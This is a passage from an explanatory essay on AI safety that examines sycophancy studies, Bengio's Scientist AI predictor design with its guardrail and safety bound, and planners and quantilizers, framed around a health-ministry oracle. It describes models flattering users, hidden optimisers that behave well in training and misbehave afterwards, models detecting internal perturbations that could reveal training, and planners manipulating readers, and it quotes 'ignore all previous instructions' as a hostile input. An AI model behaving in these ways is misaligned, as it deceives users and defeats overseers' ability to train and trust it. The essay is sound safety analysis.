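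This can distort forecasts without giving the model a goal. RLHF often includes a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model. In theory, the tuned model then produces an answer $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0(a)$ is the pretrained probability, $r(a)$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model would warn the ministry of an epidemic 90% of the time and reassure it 10% of the time, and raters give reassurance two points more than the warning. With $\beta=1$, the tuned model reassures the ministry 45% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$, it does so 86% of the time.

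In this description, the tuned model is still a predictor, and the reward acts like evidence about which text it should predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* calls this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and considers it plausible but uncertain. Tuning might instead keep the machinery the model used to predict goal-directed people and discard the rest, leaving an agent that pursues high ratings or something else.

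Asking raters to reward only true answers doesn't solve the problem. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and colleagues summarized in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, describes a model that predicts what a security camera will show. A thief could steal a diamond from the vault and put a screen in front of the camera so the picture still shows the diamond. The model might represent the theft internally and correctly predict a picture of a diamond. The difficulty is getting the model to report the theft.

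Suppose the ministry asks its oracle for the true number of deaths rather than the number the registry will show. To train the oracle, inspectors mark its answers on 1,000 past cases, but falsified certificates fool them in ten. An oracle that reports what happened gets 990 marks, while one that reports what an inspector would believe gets 1,000. Better inspectors would narrow this gap, but both oracles would still get the same marks in the cases the inspectors got right. Their answers differ only in the cases the inspectors get wrong, which are the ones where the ministry most needs the truth.

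### Evidence from language models

Most of the experimental evidence is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, and that training a system to score well on a model of those preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises another study, in which 11 models tested on moral conflicts supported whichever side the user took in 48% of cases.

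These results concern tuned models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared successive versions of three open model families, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, to find out where the tendency comes from. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, the pretrained models had the lowest scores for deferring to users' opinions, but some of their replies were malformed, which makes those scores harder to interpret. Across the measures, supervised fine-tuning generally produced the largest single increase. Much of the flattery therefore appears before any rater's preference enters training, while the model is still learning to imitate example conversations.

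All three pretrained models did badly on a different measure, often abandoning a correct answer when a user disputed it. Each family did this less often after fine-tuning than after pretraining. In SmolLM3, however, the rate had fallen to 24.5% during an intermediate stage of training, and fine-tuning raised it to 53.4%.

Other studies disagree about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. Perez and colleagues found that they were, but a later attempt to reproduce the result on OpenAI's pretrained models failed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, which examined 13 pretrained and tuned models, attributes part of the disagreement to how sycophancy is measured. If a user's false claim lowers two models' confidence in the right answer by ten percentage points, a model that started at 55% changes its answer, while one that started at 90% doesn't. The study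 found that tuning changes a model's starting confidence far more than it changes how much a claim shifts that confidence.

Whether a model gives way also depends on the kind of challenge. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that separated deference to a claim in the prompt from giving way to a challenge that offered no alternative answer. Faced with the second kind, pretrained models largely kept their correct answers, but tuned models gave them up. We would expect imitation to produce deference to a stated claim, since a model trained on many conversations may predict that the second speaker will go along with the first.

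*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* also cites work by Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), who traced patterns of internal activity linked to different personas, including sycophantic ones, through the pretraining of two model families. Patterns from early in pretraining could still steer the finished models. Models therefore seem to learn personas in pretraining that later tuning can bring out, which fits the imitation route better than the idea that tuning creates sycophancy from nothing.

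Only the results on pretrained models concern pure predictors, and those results measure deference. None of these studies tests whether a pretrained model pursues its own goal across answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* proposes that sycophancy and harmful goal-directed behaviour are two strategies of a single system, but that is an interpretation of tuned models. A better test for an inner goal would vary the predicted writer, the question and the apparent reader, and check whether the model's errors still pushed towards the same result. Errors caused by imitation should change with the writer, and errors caused by flattery should change with the reader.

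## Scientist AI: training a predictor that has no stake in the outcome

Text prediction teaches a model to write like people with goals, and training on ratings teaches it to write what raters like. Scientist AI is a design for a predictor that would learn from the same text without learning to do either. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts would estimate their own uncertainty.

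The formal version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, appeared in June 2026 and was revised in July. Most of its authors work at LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio set up to develop the design. "Disinterested" here means that training gives the predictor no stake in what its answers bring about.

### From a press release to a probability

Suppose a manufacturer announces on 3 March that its vaccine halves deaths from the disease. An ordinary language model trains on the announcement itself and learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI first rewrites the announcement as a statement that is true whether or not the vaccine works: "On 3 March, the manufacturer stated that its vaccine halves deaths."

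Bengio and colleagues call this step epistemic contextualisation. It labels every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that a named source said something at a certain time and place. Examples include "Hello!" and the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward.

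The system treats the claim itself, that the vaccine halves deaths, as an unknown. A component called the Explainer proposes unknowns that might explain a record, and these must include whether each claim in the record is true. The predictor then estimates the probability that the claim is true.

Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with a prior estimate and reweighting it by how well each possibility explains the data. Suppose the prior chance that the vaccine works is 30%, and the manufacturer would make its announcement with a probability of 90% if the vaccine works and 60% if it doesn't. The announcement raises the estimate to

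$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.6}\approx 39\%.$$

The increase is small because the manufacturer would probably have said the same thing even if the vaccine didn't work. If hospital measurements are ten times as likely when the vaccine works as when it doesn't, they raise the estimate from 39% to about 87%.

In the real design, a neural network approximates such calculations over a very large number of statements. For hard questions, the Explainer can generate several sets of intermediate statements. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement, and the system averages the results.

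With the marking, the predictor learns that the finance official argued for a bigger budget, and a good explanation is that he wants one. The predictor can represent his wish without having to continue his memo. The ministry can also ask how likely a particular treatment is to work, instead of asking for a document headed "A complete cure" and worrying about who its most likely author is.

A user could still make the system imitate the ambitious former minister word by word, because ordinary next-word prediction can, in principle, be rebuilt by asking for the probability of each possible continuation. Bengio and colleagues show this and offer it as a reason to think that the design loses no capability.

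The paper lists requirements for the marking but gives no algorithm for it, and the boundary between the two kinds of record isn't settled. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among factual statements, whereas the 2026 paper treats a communicated scientific theory as a communication act, so that the predictor doesn't have to take it as true. Death certificates are a hard case for the ministry. If the system marks them as measurements, the predictor has to take the falsified ones as true, but marking them as statements by doctors lets it account for reasons the doctors may have had to lie.

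The design also relies on the predictor learning the intended meaning of "true". The fact that a vaccine works would explain many favourable reports, but so would a widespread belief that it works. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to choose the factual explanation, because one fact can explain measurements and reports by many authors in many languages, and beliefs usually have causes in the world. They describe this as an assumption to test, for instance by comparing answers about a claim with answers about who asserts it. The assumption is plausible for vaccines, where there are trials and death counts, but weaker in fields where nearly every record is somebody's opinion.

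### What training must not reward

Consequence-invariant training is training in which the effects of the model's deployed answers never influence which model is selected. Bengio and colleagues forbid any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what anyone expects or wants them to cause. For the ministry, the rule works out as follows:

| Practice | Allowed? |
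|---|---|
| Reward the predictor when officials follow its advice | No |
| Keep whichever saved version made the most accurate live forecasts | No |
| Penalise the predictor because an answer led to deaths | No |
| Train it to forecast what officials will do after reading "60,000" | Yes |
| Add this year's death toll to the records for training next year's predictor | Yes |

Training must not penalise the predictor for deaths, because training it to prevent them would encourage it to distort its forecasts whenever a false one might save lives. Instead, the design uses a separate check on the answers to prevent harm.

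The ban on choosing between saved versions prevents the kind of selection that led population-based training to favour learners that invested in the future. The ban also applies to later generations, since deployment outcomes must not affect which future predictors are selected. An organisation therefore could not keep using certain oracles because they had been the most accurate. It would find this hard to obey, because a forecaster's record is the natural reason to keep or replace it.

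Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. They consider every way of relabelling the future that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Training is consequence-invariant if none of these relabellings changes how it treats predictors.

The paper's example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step. Any chance of "up" that the predictor announces between 25% and 75% becomes the actual chance. To keep the number near 10, a predictor would announce 75% whenever the number was below 10, including at 3 and at −3. But swapping up and down turns 3 into −3 and 75% into 25%. A predictor that treats mirror images alike and announces 75% at 3 must therefore announce 25% at −3, so it can't aim for 10.

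It can still aim for zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this and add that the protection depends on the number of such symmetries, which they don't analyse. A death toll has no obvious mirror image, so for the ministry the plain rule about rewards probably provides most of the protection. The formal requirement also applies to the training process and not to each predictor along the way, because a half-trained network will make lopsided errors.

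### Checking an answer before releasing it

A scaffold of ordinary program code sits between the predictor and the user. The designers specify a harmful event, $H$. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate how likely $H$ is if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. If the difference is too large, the user gets "noprediction" instead.

LawZero illustrates this with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance of success at 55%. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

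The guardrail measures the increase in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm. Going from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69, while going from 50% to 67% adds 0.71. A threshold of 0.6 would block both answers. That is sensible when $H$ is the loss of human control over AI, but a health ministry might find that the system withholds many answers because of tiny risks.

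Comparing each answer with silence also assumes that silence is safe, which may not be true in an epidemic. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold.

When a forecast would change what it predicts, the scaffold looks for a fixed point $q$:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\operatorname{do}(\text{release } q)\big).$$

Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate of statement $y$ in context $x$, and "do" means that the predictor treats the release as an outside action and works out its effects. If there is no fixed point, the scaffold can release a number close to being one. If there are several, it chooses by a written and audited rule, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted chance of harm. In the bank-run case, the scaffold would announce 10%.

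People can read such a rule, which is better than having a network choose for unknown reasons. (Heitzig's set-valued oracle avoids the choice.) But the rule can also cause an extreme intervention. Suppose the designers define harm as a toll above 20,000, and a forecast of either 40,000 or 11,300 would come true if issued. The scaffold picks 11,300, and officials seal off the province to keep the toll to that number. An auditor could trace this to the rule, but sealing off a province would be listed as a harm only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

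Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if a definition of harm could withstand optimisation pressure, it would arguably solve the alignment problem. They think theirs can be imperfect because only the guardrail uses it, and the predictor is never trained on it. Choosing between two or three fixed points applies much less pressure than training would, but in this example it is enough to make an imperfect definition fail.

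### The safety bound

The posterior has no hidden aims about its own answers. But a trained network only approximates the posterior, and the approximation might contain such aims. The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at any stage.

A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after passing the guardrail, raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. The theorem groups predictors into loss bands, each containing predictors with about the same training penalty. It then uses two numbers:

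- $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band among randomly initialised networks, before training starts.
- $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within any band.

The theorem states that

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The proof is short. Within each band, the dangerous share is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$ before training, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. The share after training is therefore at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$ in every band, so its average over the bands is too.

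Suppose that at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and that training multiplies that share by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. That limit rises to 10% if $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100 million, and to 100% if it is a billion, in which case the ministry learns nothing from it.

The theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, which is a very weak condition. No share can exceed 100%, so if one predictor in a billion in a band is dangerous, a factor of a billion always suffices. The conclusion therefore depends on $C_{\text{bad}}$ being small, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but do not prove. They also say that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

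They argue that consequence-invariant training provides no signal towards dangerous predictors. It can still favour other properties, such as coherence, so $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be large only if some property that training favours happened to be much more common among dangerous predictors.

An internal search might be such a property. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, training builds a search into a network because one search helps in many situations. Suppose that, among randomly initialised networks within some loss band, one in a million contains a search and one in a billion is dangerous, and that all the dangerous ones contain a search. If training leaves only networks that contain a search, the dangerous share rises a millionfold, to one in a thousand, even though nothing in training rewards danger.

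This example means that the absence of a direct reward for danger isn't enough to keep $C_{\text{bad}}$ small. The example doesn't refute the argument, because its numbers are invented and a search needn't be dangerous.

For readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small, the paper gives a weaker result that needs no assumption about $C_{\text{bad}}$. With unlimited training, the predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. Real predictors, however, receive only a finite amount of training.

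### Why harmful errors would have to be coordinated

The case for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually do severe damage to 100 healthy users. For each user, the predictor would have to approve about 100 harmful replies. If 1% of predictors make any one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

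$$0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}.$$

This estimate depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If one predictor in 10,000 has learned that any reply in a soothing tone is harmless, it makes all the errors at once, and the dangerous share is one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't assume independence and that the estimate only gives a sense of scale.

An appendix to their paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. All predictors in a loss band have about the same total error, which can be spread over many directions, and harm requires a large part of it to fall in a few of them. If 100 out of 10,000 directions matter for the harm, a predictor with randomly spread errors has on average 1% of its squared error in those 100. By the paper's formula, fewer than one in $10^{313}$ such predictors would have 10% or more there.

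This again depends on the errors being spread at random, but a network's errors tend to share causes because it answers every question with the same weights. According to the appendix, the protection can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where the predictor can vary widely with little penalty.

The training penalty partly protects against shared causes. The design requires training to include enough questions about harm that a predictor that treated every soothing reply as true would often be wrong, and its penalty would put it in a worse band. A tendency that appeared only in rare circumstances would add much less to the penalty. How rare dangerous predictors are therefore depends on how networks generalise, which has to be tested by experiment.

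The argument does not cover harm caused by a single answer that is an honest mistake. If the predictor has too little data and tells the ministry that a contaminated batch of vaccine is almost certainly safe, thousands of people may die without any coordination between errors. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a real hazard barely counts if the records give no reason to suspect it.

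Small risks may also accumulate. With a threshold of 0.05, the guardrail would release 1,000 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.01. If these effects add up, they raise a risk of one in 10,000 to about 69%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that a perfect predictor's answers would stay within the limit over the whole deployment. They suggest dividing a fixed risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

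### Hidden optimisers and hidden knowledge

Bengio and colleagues do not treat inner optimisers separately in the theorem. Whatever happens inside a network can do harm only by producing coordinated errors on the guardrail's questions, so the bound already covers it. This argument is correct, but it turns the problem of inner optimisers into the problem of estimating $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$.

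The design makes it harder for an inner optimiser to behave well during training and misbehave afterwards. The robot that went to the right corner for two episodes and then changed course needed a count of past episodes. The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it gives the same answer to the same question in training and in use. A network that lied only after training would have to recognise later questions by their content, such as a recent date.

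A model might also find clues in its own internal activity. LawZero researchers tested language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence, they either switched off part of its internal activity (dropout) or added random noise, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. All the models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and with examples they could learn to distinguish dropout from noise. Since developers have used dropout in training and sometimes add noise during use, the researchers discuss whether such clues could reveal to a model that it is in training. A model that notices a disturbance won't necessarily act on it, but designers who rely on training and use looking alike to the model have to take the possibility seriously.

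The other familiar difficulty is latent knowledge, which a network represents internally but doesn't report. Marking sources helps in the ministry's case, where false certificates could fool the inspectors, because it treats "An inspector found 40,000 deaths" and "40,000 people died" as different statements. The ministry can ask about the second. The Explainer also has to put its reasoning into words, and training penalises steps whose probabilities contradict each other.

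According to a summary of his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio holds that such a system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. The 2026 paper more cautiously describes the problem as only partly mitigated, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express in sentences. The paper's guarantee against confident errors is also an average over the questions people are likely to ask, so it permits confident errors on unusual questions, including many of those a new epidemic would raise.

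### Objections from outside

Some readers of the 2025 paper thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and non-agents. A model that learns to predict deceptive people also learns how deception works, and it might use deception itself. If it predicted well enough, it would at least know how to get around most of the proposed safeguards. These readers still expected the proposals to make systems less agentic, but doubted that the safeguards would work on superhuman systems.

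LawZero's later account, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as matters of degree. The goal is to limit affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have explained the non-agentic framing better, and that in the short term the predictor would be used to improve the monitors that companies already place around untrusted agents.

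The graded account addresses the complaint about wording. It also makes the safety claim harder to state, because a predictor that is only slightly goal-directed might still be dangerous if it is intelligent enough. The theorem partly avoids this difficulty by defining danger by the harm that answers cause, which doesn't require a definition of an agent.

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post written before the formal paper, objects that an honest answer can be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. The guardrail should catch this if the designers have listed the relevant harm and the predictor foresees it. But the formal paper explicitly excludes cases where people misuse honest answers, and it doesn't cover the safety of scaffolds that turn the predictor into part of an agent.

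The post's other main objection is that nobody can learn what causes what from observation alone. If vaccinated people die less often, the vaccine may protect them, or healthier people may be more likely to get vaccinated. To find out, someone has to intervene or start with assumptions about causes. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede effects and that what people say about causes is usually right.

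The predictor can learn from any randomised trial in its records without having run it, and the scaffold can collect further information under written rules. The objection is stronger when no one has run the experiment. If no government has ever sealed off a province during such an epidemic, the predictor's forecast of the result should be very uncertain, and a rival system that can experiment will learn faster. According to the post, LawZero will probably stay behind laboratories whose systems explore for themselves.

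An objection in the same post is that it's odd to want a system that predicts the world but can't model itself. Other readers added that forecasts for a world without the system would be less accurate in the world that contains it. The 2026 version largely addresses this complaint because the predictor forecasts the effects of its own released answers.

The theorem covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether its guarantee holds when many interact. A bank, a newspaper and a ministry could each run a predictor that passes its own guardrail, and yet the predictors' answers could together cause a harm that none would cause alone.

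The theorem also doesn't cover hostile inputs, although marking sources should help. The system would record "ignore all previous instructions" as something that somebody wrote, and it isn't trained to obey instructions. Someone who tampered with the marking process, or chose training records to bring about a particular outcome, could still mislead it.

### What experiments could show

*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the formal paper, claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only concerns the chance that training produces a hidden schemer. A guardrail that withholds accurate answers because they might cause harm is itself a trade-off.

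The experiments on the paper's assumptions are proposals, according to the release. The only experiment on LawZero's research page is the study of disturbed language models, which didn't involve a predictor trained by the Scientist AI method. Building such a predictor would be a large undertaking because the design calls for training from marked records rather than adapting an existing language model. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing model could still give useful evidence. Researchers could give two copies of a language model the same additional data, mark the sources for only one copy, and compare how often each defers to a user or repeats a popular falsehood.

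The bound is harder to test. The paper proposes training many networks from independent random starts and searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be only weak evidence for it. Even if a perfect test found no dangerous predictors among 1,000 independently trained networks, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level. Measuring $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be even harder, because it concerns networks that are accurate before any training, and a random start almost never produces one.

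## When people or programs act on the answers

Suppose one of these designs succeeds completely, and the health ministry gets an oracle that answers honestly and has no goals. An official asks it which plan would reduce next year's deaths the most. The oracle compares many plans and names the one with the lowest expected death toll. The ministry carries out that plan, sealing off the worst-hit province and posting soldiers on the roads.

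The oracle worked as intended. The official asked for the plan that scores best on recorded deaths, which was also the objective of the ministry's agent in the original comparison. Searching the same plans with the same objective gives the same result, whether or not the system has goals of its own. With the oracle, though, people have to carry out the plan, and they can refuse.

### A planner that only shows its results

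Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this difference was very important. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for neglecting it. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of his critique, uses the example of Google Maps, which scores several routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the program would make it trick her into taking that route.

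Karnofsky compares two kinds of program, which he calls tools and agents. Both first use a fixed set of data to calculate which action would maximise some parameter. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the intermediate steps the action would lead to and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from what follows it, so they can choose which kind of program to write.

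His tool is an oracle in the plain sense, since it only outputs answers. He didn't regard it as one because the oracles people discussed at the time were mostly agents locked in a box.

The summary can be very useful. Suppose it shows that sealing off the province would save 9,000 lives and a vaccination drive would save 8,500. An agent would seal off the province to save the other 500. Most ministers would choose the vaccines, even if they had never written down how much they value freedom of movement.

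In a reply the same year, Yudkowsky said that the summary is one of the hard parts. A chess program's reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If an oracle prints a DNA sequence for a protein that cures a cancer, biologists can't tell by reading it how the protein will fold. The programmers could require plans that people understand, but then the search also has to optimise for understanding, and somebody has to define understanding without rewarding plans that are merely convincing.

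Both are right, but about different plans. A minister can see what is wrong with posting soldiers on the roads, but even her experts can't see what is wrong with a 400-page vaccine design until they test it. Even a plan that people can read may leave out some consequences, because no summary can list them all. An answer to a question about deaths can be honest without mentioning that the plan would also bankrupt the province's farmers.

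### Whether the danger is in the planner or the plan

In a written conversation in September 2021, Ngo asked Yudkowsky about a system that only writes down its plans for people to look at, instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how the system selects the plans. He gave the example of a superintelligence that designs a tiny machine to be built from DNA. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read the DNA sequence and retype it into an email, compared with letting the system send it to the laboratory itself.

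He suggested thinking of a powerful planner as a faulty time machine without a mind, which emits whatever output will in fact lead to the most paperclips. If that output would also lead to the death of its builders, the machine will still emit it. On this view, the danger comes from the fact that certain harmful actions lead to the target, and any strong enough search for the target will find them. In the ministry's case, falsifying death certificates lowers the recorded toll more easily than medicine does.

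Ngo proposed a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky accepted that it would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and pointed out that somebody could describe the real world to it and call that a hypothetical. Nate Soares, who moderated, said the remaining difference was that the planner describes its plans and an agent executes them. Yudkowsky agreed, but said the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from the agent.

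That reply is about how easily somebody could convert the planner. It doesn't show that an unconverted planner is as dangerous as the agent. A ministry that reads every plan and rejects many is in a better position than one whose agent has already closed the roads.

Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system designing such machines. Whether an honest oracle would manipulate its readers depends on the wording of the question. If the ministry asks, "Which plan would save the most lives if we carried it out?", the oracle compares plans on the assumption that the ministry acts, so the answer gains nothing from being persuasive. The honest answer to "What should you print to save the most lives?" is whatever text would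 have the best effect on its readers, which may well be a lie. The first question is much safer, though the plan may still involve deceiving somebody else, such as the governor of the province.

They also disagreed about what a good planner has to be like. Ngo thought that people seek power largely because evolution rewarded it, and that training a system on science would reward it much less. His later write-up, *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, started from the observation that AI had met several grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. Yudkowsky expected the skills to overlap, just as nobody can learn to drive a red car well without becoming nearly able to drive a blue one.

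They disagreed less about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought it plausible that engineers could build a superhuman theorem-prover that wasn't an agent, and a computer can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. But he doubted that any task of that kind would be enough to stop other people's dangerous AI from destroying the world, which was what he wanted a planner for. A health ministry's plan has a much lower standard to meet. Yudkowsky thought the danger came from how hard a system must work to find a plan, so by his argument the risk should rise with the strength of the search. Planning a vaccination timetable takes far less work than designing a machine that could disarm every rival laboratory.

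### How a stronger search finds the disaster

A simple model shows how fast it can rise. Suppose one plan in a million would be disastrous, and that the disastrous plans also score highest on the ministry's objective. Falsifying every certificate is a plan of this sort. If the oracle draws $n$ plans at random and names the best, it names a disastrous one whenever the draw contains at least one. With $p$ as the share of disastrous plans, the probability is

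$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Plans compared | Chance that the best one is disastrous |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |
| Every possible plan | 100% |

The oracle is equally honest in every row. Each time, it correctly names the plan with the best score.

The table also shows why early experience can mislead. A ministry that ran 100 separate searches of 1,000 plans each would have a 90% chance of never seeing a disastrous plan. If it then bought a faster computer and searched a million plans in one search, the next answer would more likely than not be a disastrous plan.

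The result depends on the disastrous plans scoring highest, because searching harder wouldn't favour them if they scored no better than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives reasons to expect that some will score well. It distinguishes four forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they select for high scores on it. It suggests that these forms appear roughly in sequence as optimisation gets stronger.

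In the regressional form, even a choice between ten drafts tends to favour the one whose benefits somebody overestimated. The causal form appears with a little more pressure. If a ministry scores plans by clinic visits because healthy provinces have many, it gets plans that raise visits without preventing deaths. The extremal form appears when the search reaches unusual plans, such as the sealed province, where fewer deaths no longer go with better lives. The adversarial form requires somebody else who is optimising, such as hospital managers who falsify certificates once their budgets depend on them. *Embedded Agency* notes that this form is the hardest to observe under weak optimisation, partly because such adversaries have reason to wait.

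Inspection makes a disaster much less likely. Suppose inspectors recognise 99 of every 100 disastrous plans, accept every safe one, and work down the oracle's ranking until they accept a plan. With a million plans, the chance that the ministry carries out a disaster falls from 63% to about 1%. This is the best case for Karnofsky's position, and an agent that acts on its first choice gets none of the benefit.

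But if the oracle searches a billion plans, about 1,000 of them will be disastrous, and about ten of those will look fine to the inspectors. If the inspectors keep rejecting plans and moving to the next, they will almost certainly reach one of the ten. They would have to reject about a hundred first, which ought to worry them. A rule to stop searching after the first rejection would keep the risk at 1%.

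Adding "officials will approve it" to the objective would be worse, because the search would then skip the 990 plans that inspectors recognise and choose from the ten they don't.

### Drawing from the top one per cent

The ministry could also deliberately search less hard. One precise method is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016). *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), describes how it works. The designers choose a base distribution, such as the plans that human officials might write, each weighted by how likely they are to write it. The quantilizer ranks these plans by score, keeps the top fraction $q$, and draws one of them at random.

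If $q$ is 1%, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any set of disastrous plans $D$,

$$P_{\text{quantilizer}}(D)\le\frac{P_{\text{base}}(D)}{q}.$$

If one plan in a million is disastrous, the chance of picking one is at most 100 in a million, or one in 10,000, even if every disastrous plan is in the top 1%. Nobody has to know which plans are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. You will probably get a good one without inspecting any.

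The same limit applies to expected harm. MIRI reports that relying on a quantilizer with $q$ at 1% does at most 100 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and that quantilizing is the best strategy with such a limit. If no plan may become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, the highest expected score comes from making the best plan 100 times as likely, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out, which happens after exactly the top 1%.

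In this example, naming the best of 100 random plans carries a risk of just under one in 10,000, nearly the same as drawing from the top 1%. The chosen plan is slightly worse on average, ranking at about the 99.0th percentile rather than the 99.5th.

However, a quantilizer's caution also leads to worse plans. Suppose a typical official's plan saves 1,000 lives a year, a plan from the top 1% saves 6,000, and the best safe plan saves 15,000. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% gives up about 9,000 lives a year to avoid a disastrous plan that inspection would probably have caught. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects the approach because weaker optimisation restricts a system's planning everywhere, including where strong planning would be harmless, and it doesn't expect the gain in safety to justify this. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers,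 describes the fraction as something users can adjust to their tolerance for risk, which is true, but each reduction in risk makes the plans worse.

They also have to know how common disasters are in the base distribution. To confirm a rate of one in a million, someone would have to examine several million plans and recognise the bad ones. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the risk at $q=1\%$ can reach 10%. If it is one in 100 or higher, the risk can reach 100% and the method gives no protection. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

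*Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. For the ministry, that could mean having a language model write plans as officials would and keeping only the top 1%. But selecting improbably good plans can also favor those whose likeliest author is a manipulative AI. If one plan in 1,000 is of this kind, keeping only the top 1% can raise their share to about 9%, close to the 10% that the quantilizer's limit allows.

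MIRI mentions two further weaknesses that Taylor found. One is that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. In a severe epidemic, an ordinary order from the ministry can lead to thousands of deaths, so a guarantee of no more than 100 times the ordinary harm offers little protection.

Quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A ministry that drew one plan a day for ten years, at a risk of one in 10,000 each time, would have a 31% chance of drawing at least one disaster. The risk can be much higher if each draw is a step in a longer plan. Suppose a disaster takes five steps, and officials would take each of them 1% of the time. Officials acting alone would take all five about once in 10 billion attempts. But if those steps make up the top 1% of options at every stage, a quantilizer that draws from the top 1% one step at a time will take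 all five every time. To keep the guarantee, it has to draw the whole plan at once, before seeing how the first steps turn out.

The method answers one familiar objection to moderate goals, which is that a system that only needs a good enough result might get it by building another system that maximises. MIRI explains that a quantilizer will rarely do this if such delegation is very rare in the base distribution. In 2015 hardly any official's plan for an epidemic would have included handing the job to an autonomous AI, but a distribution based on what officials write in 2026 would include such plans fairly often.

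### Asking for a forecast or for a plan

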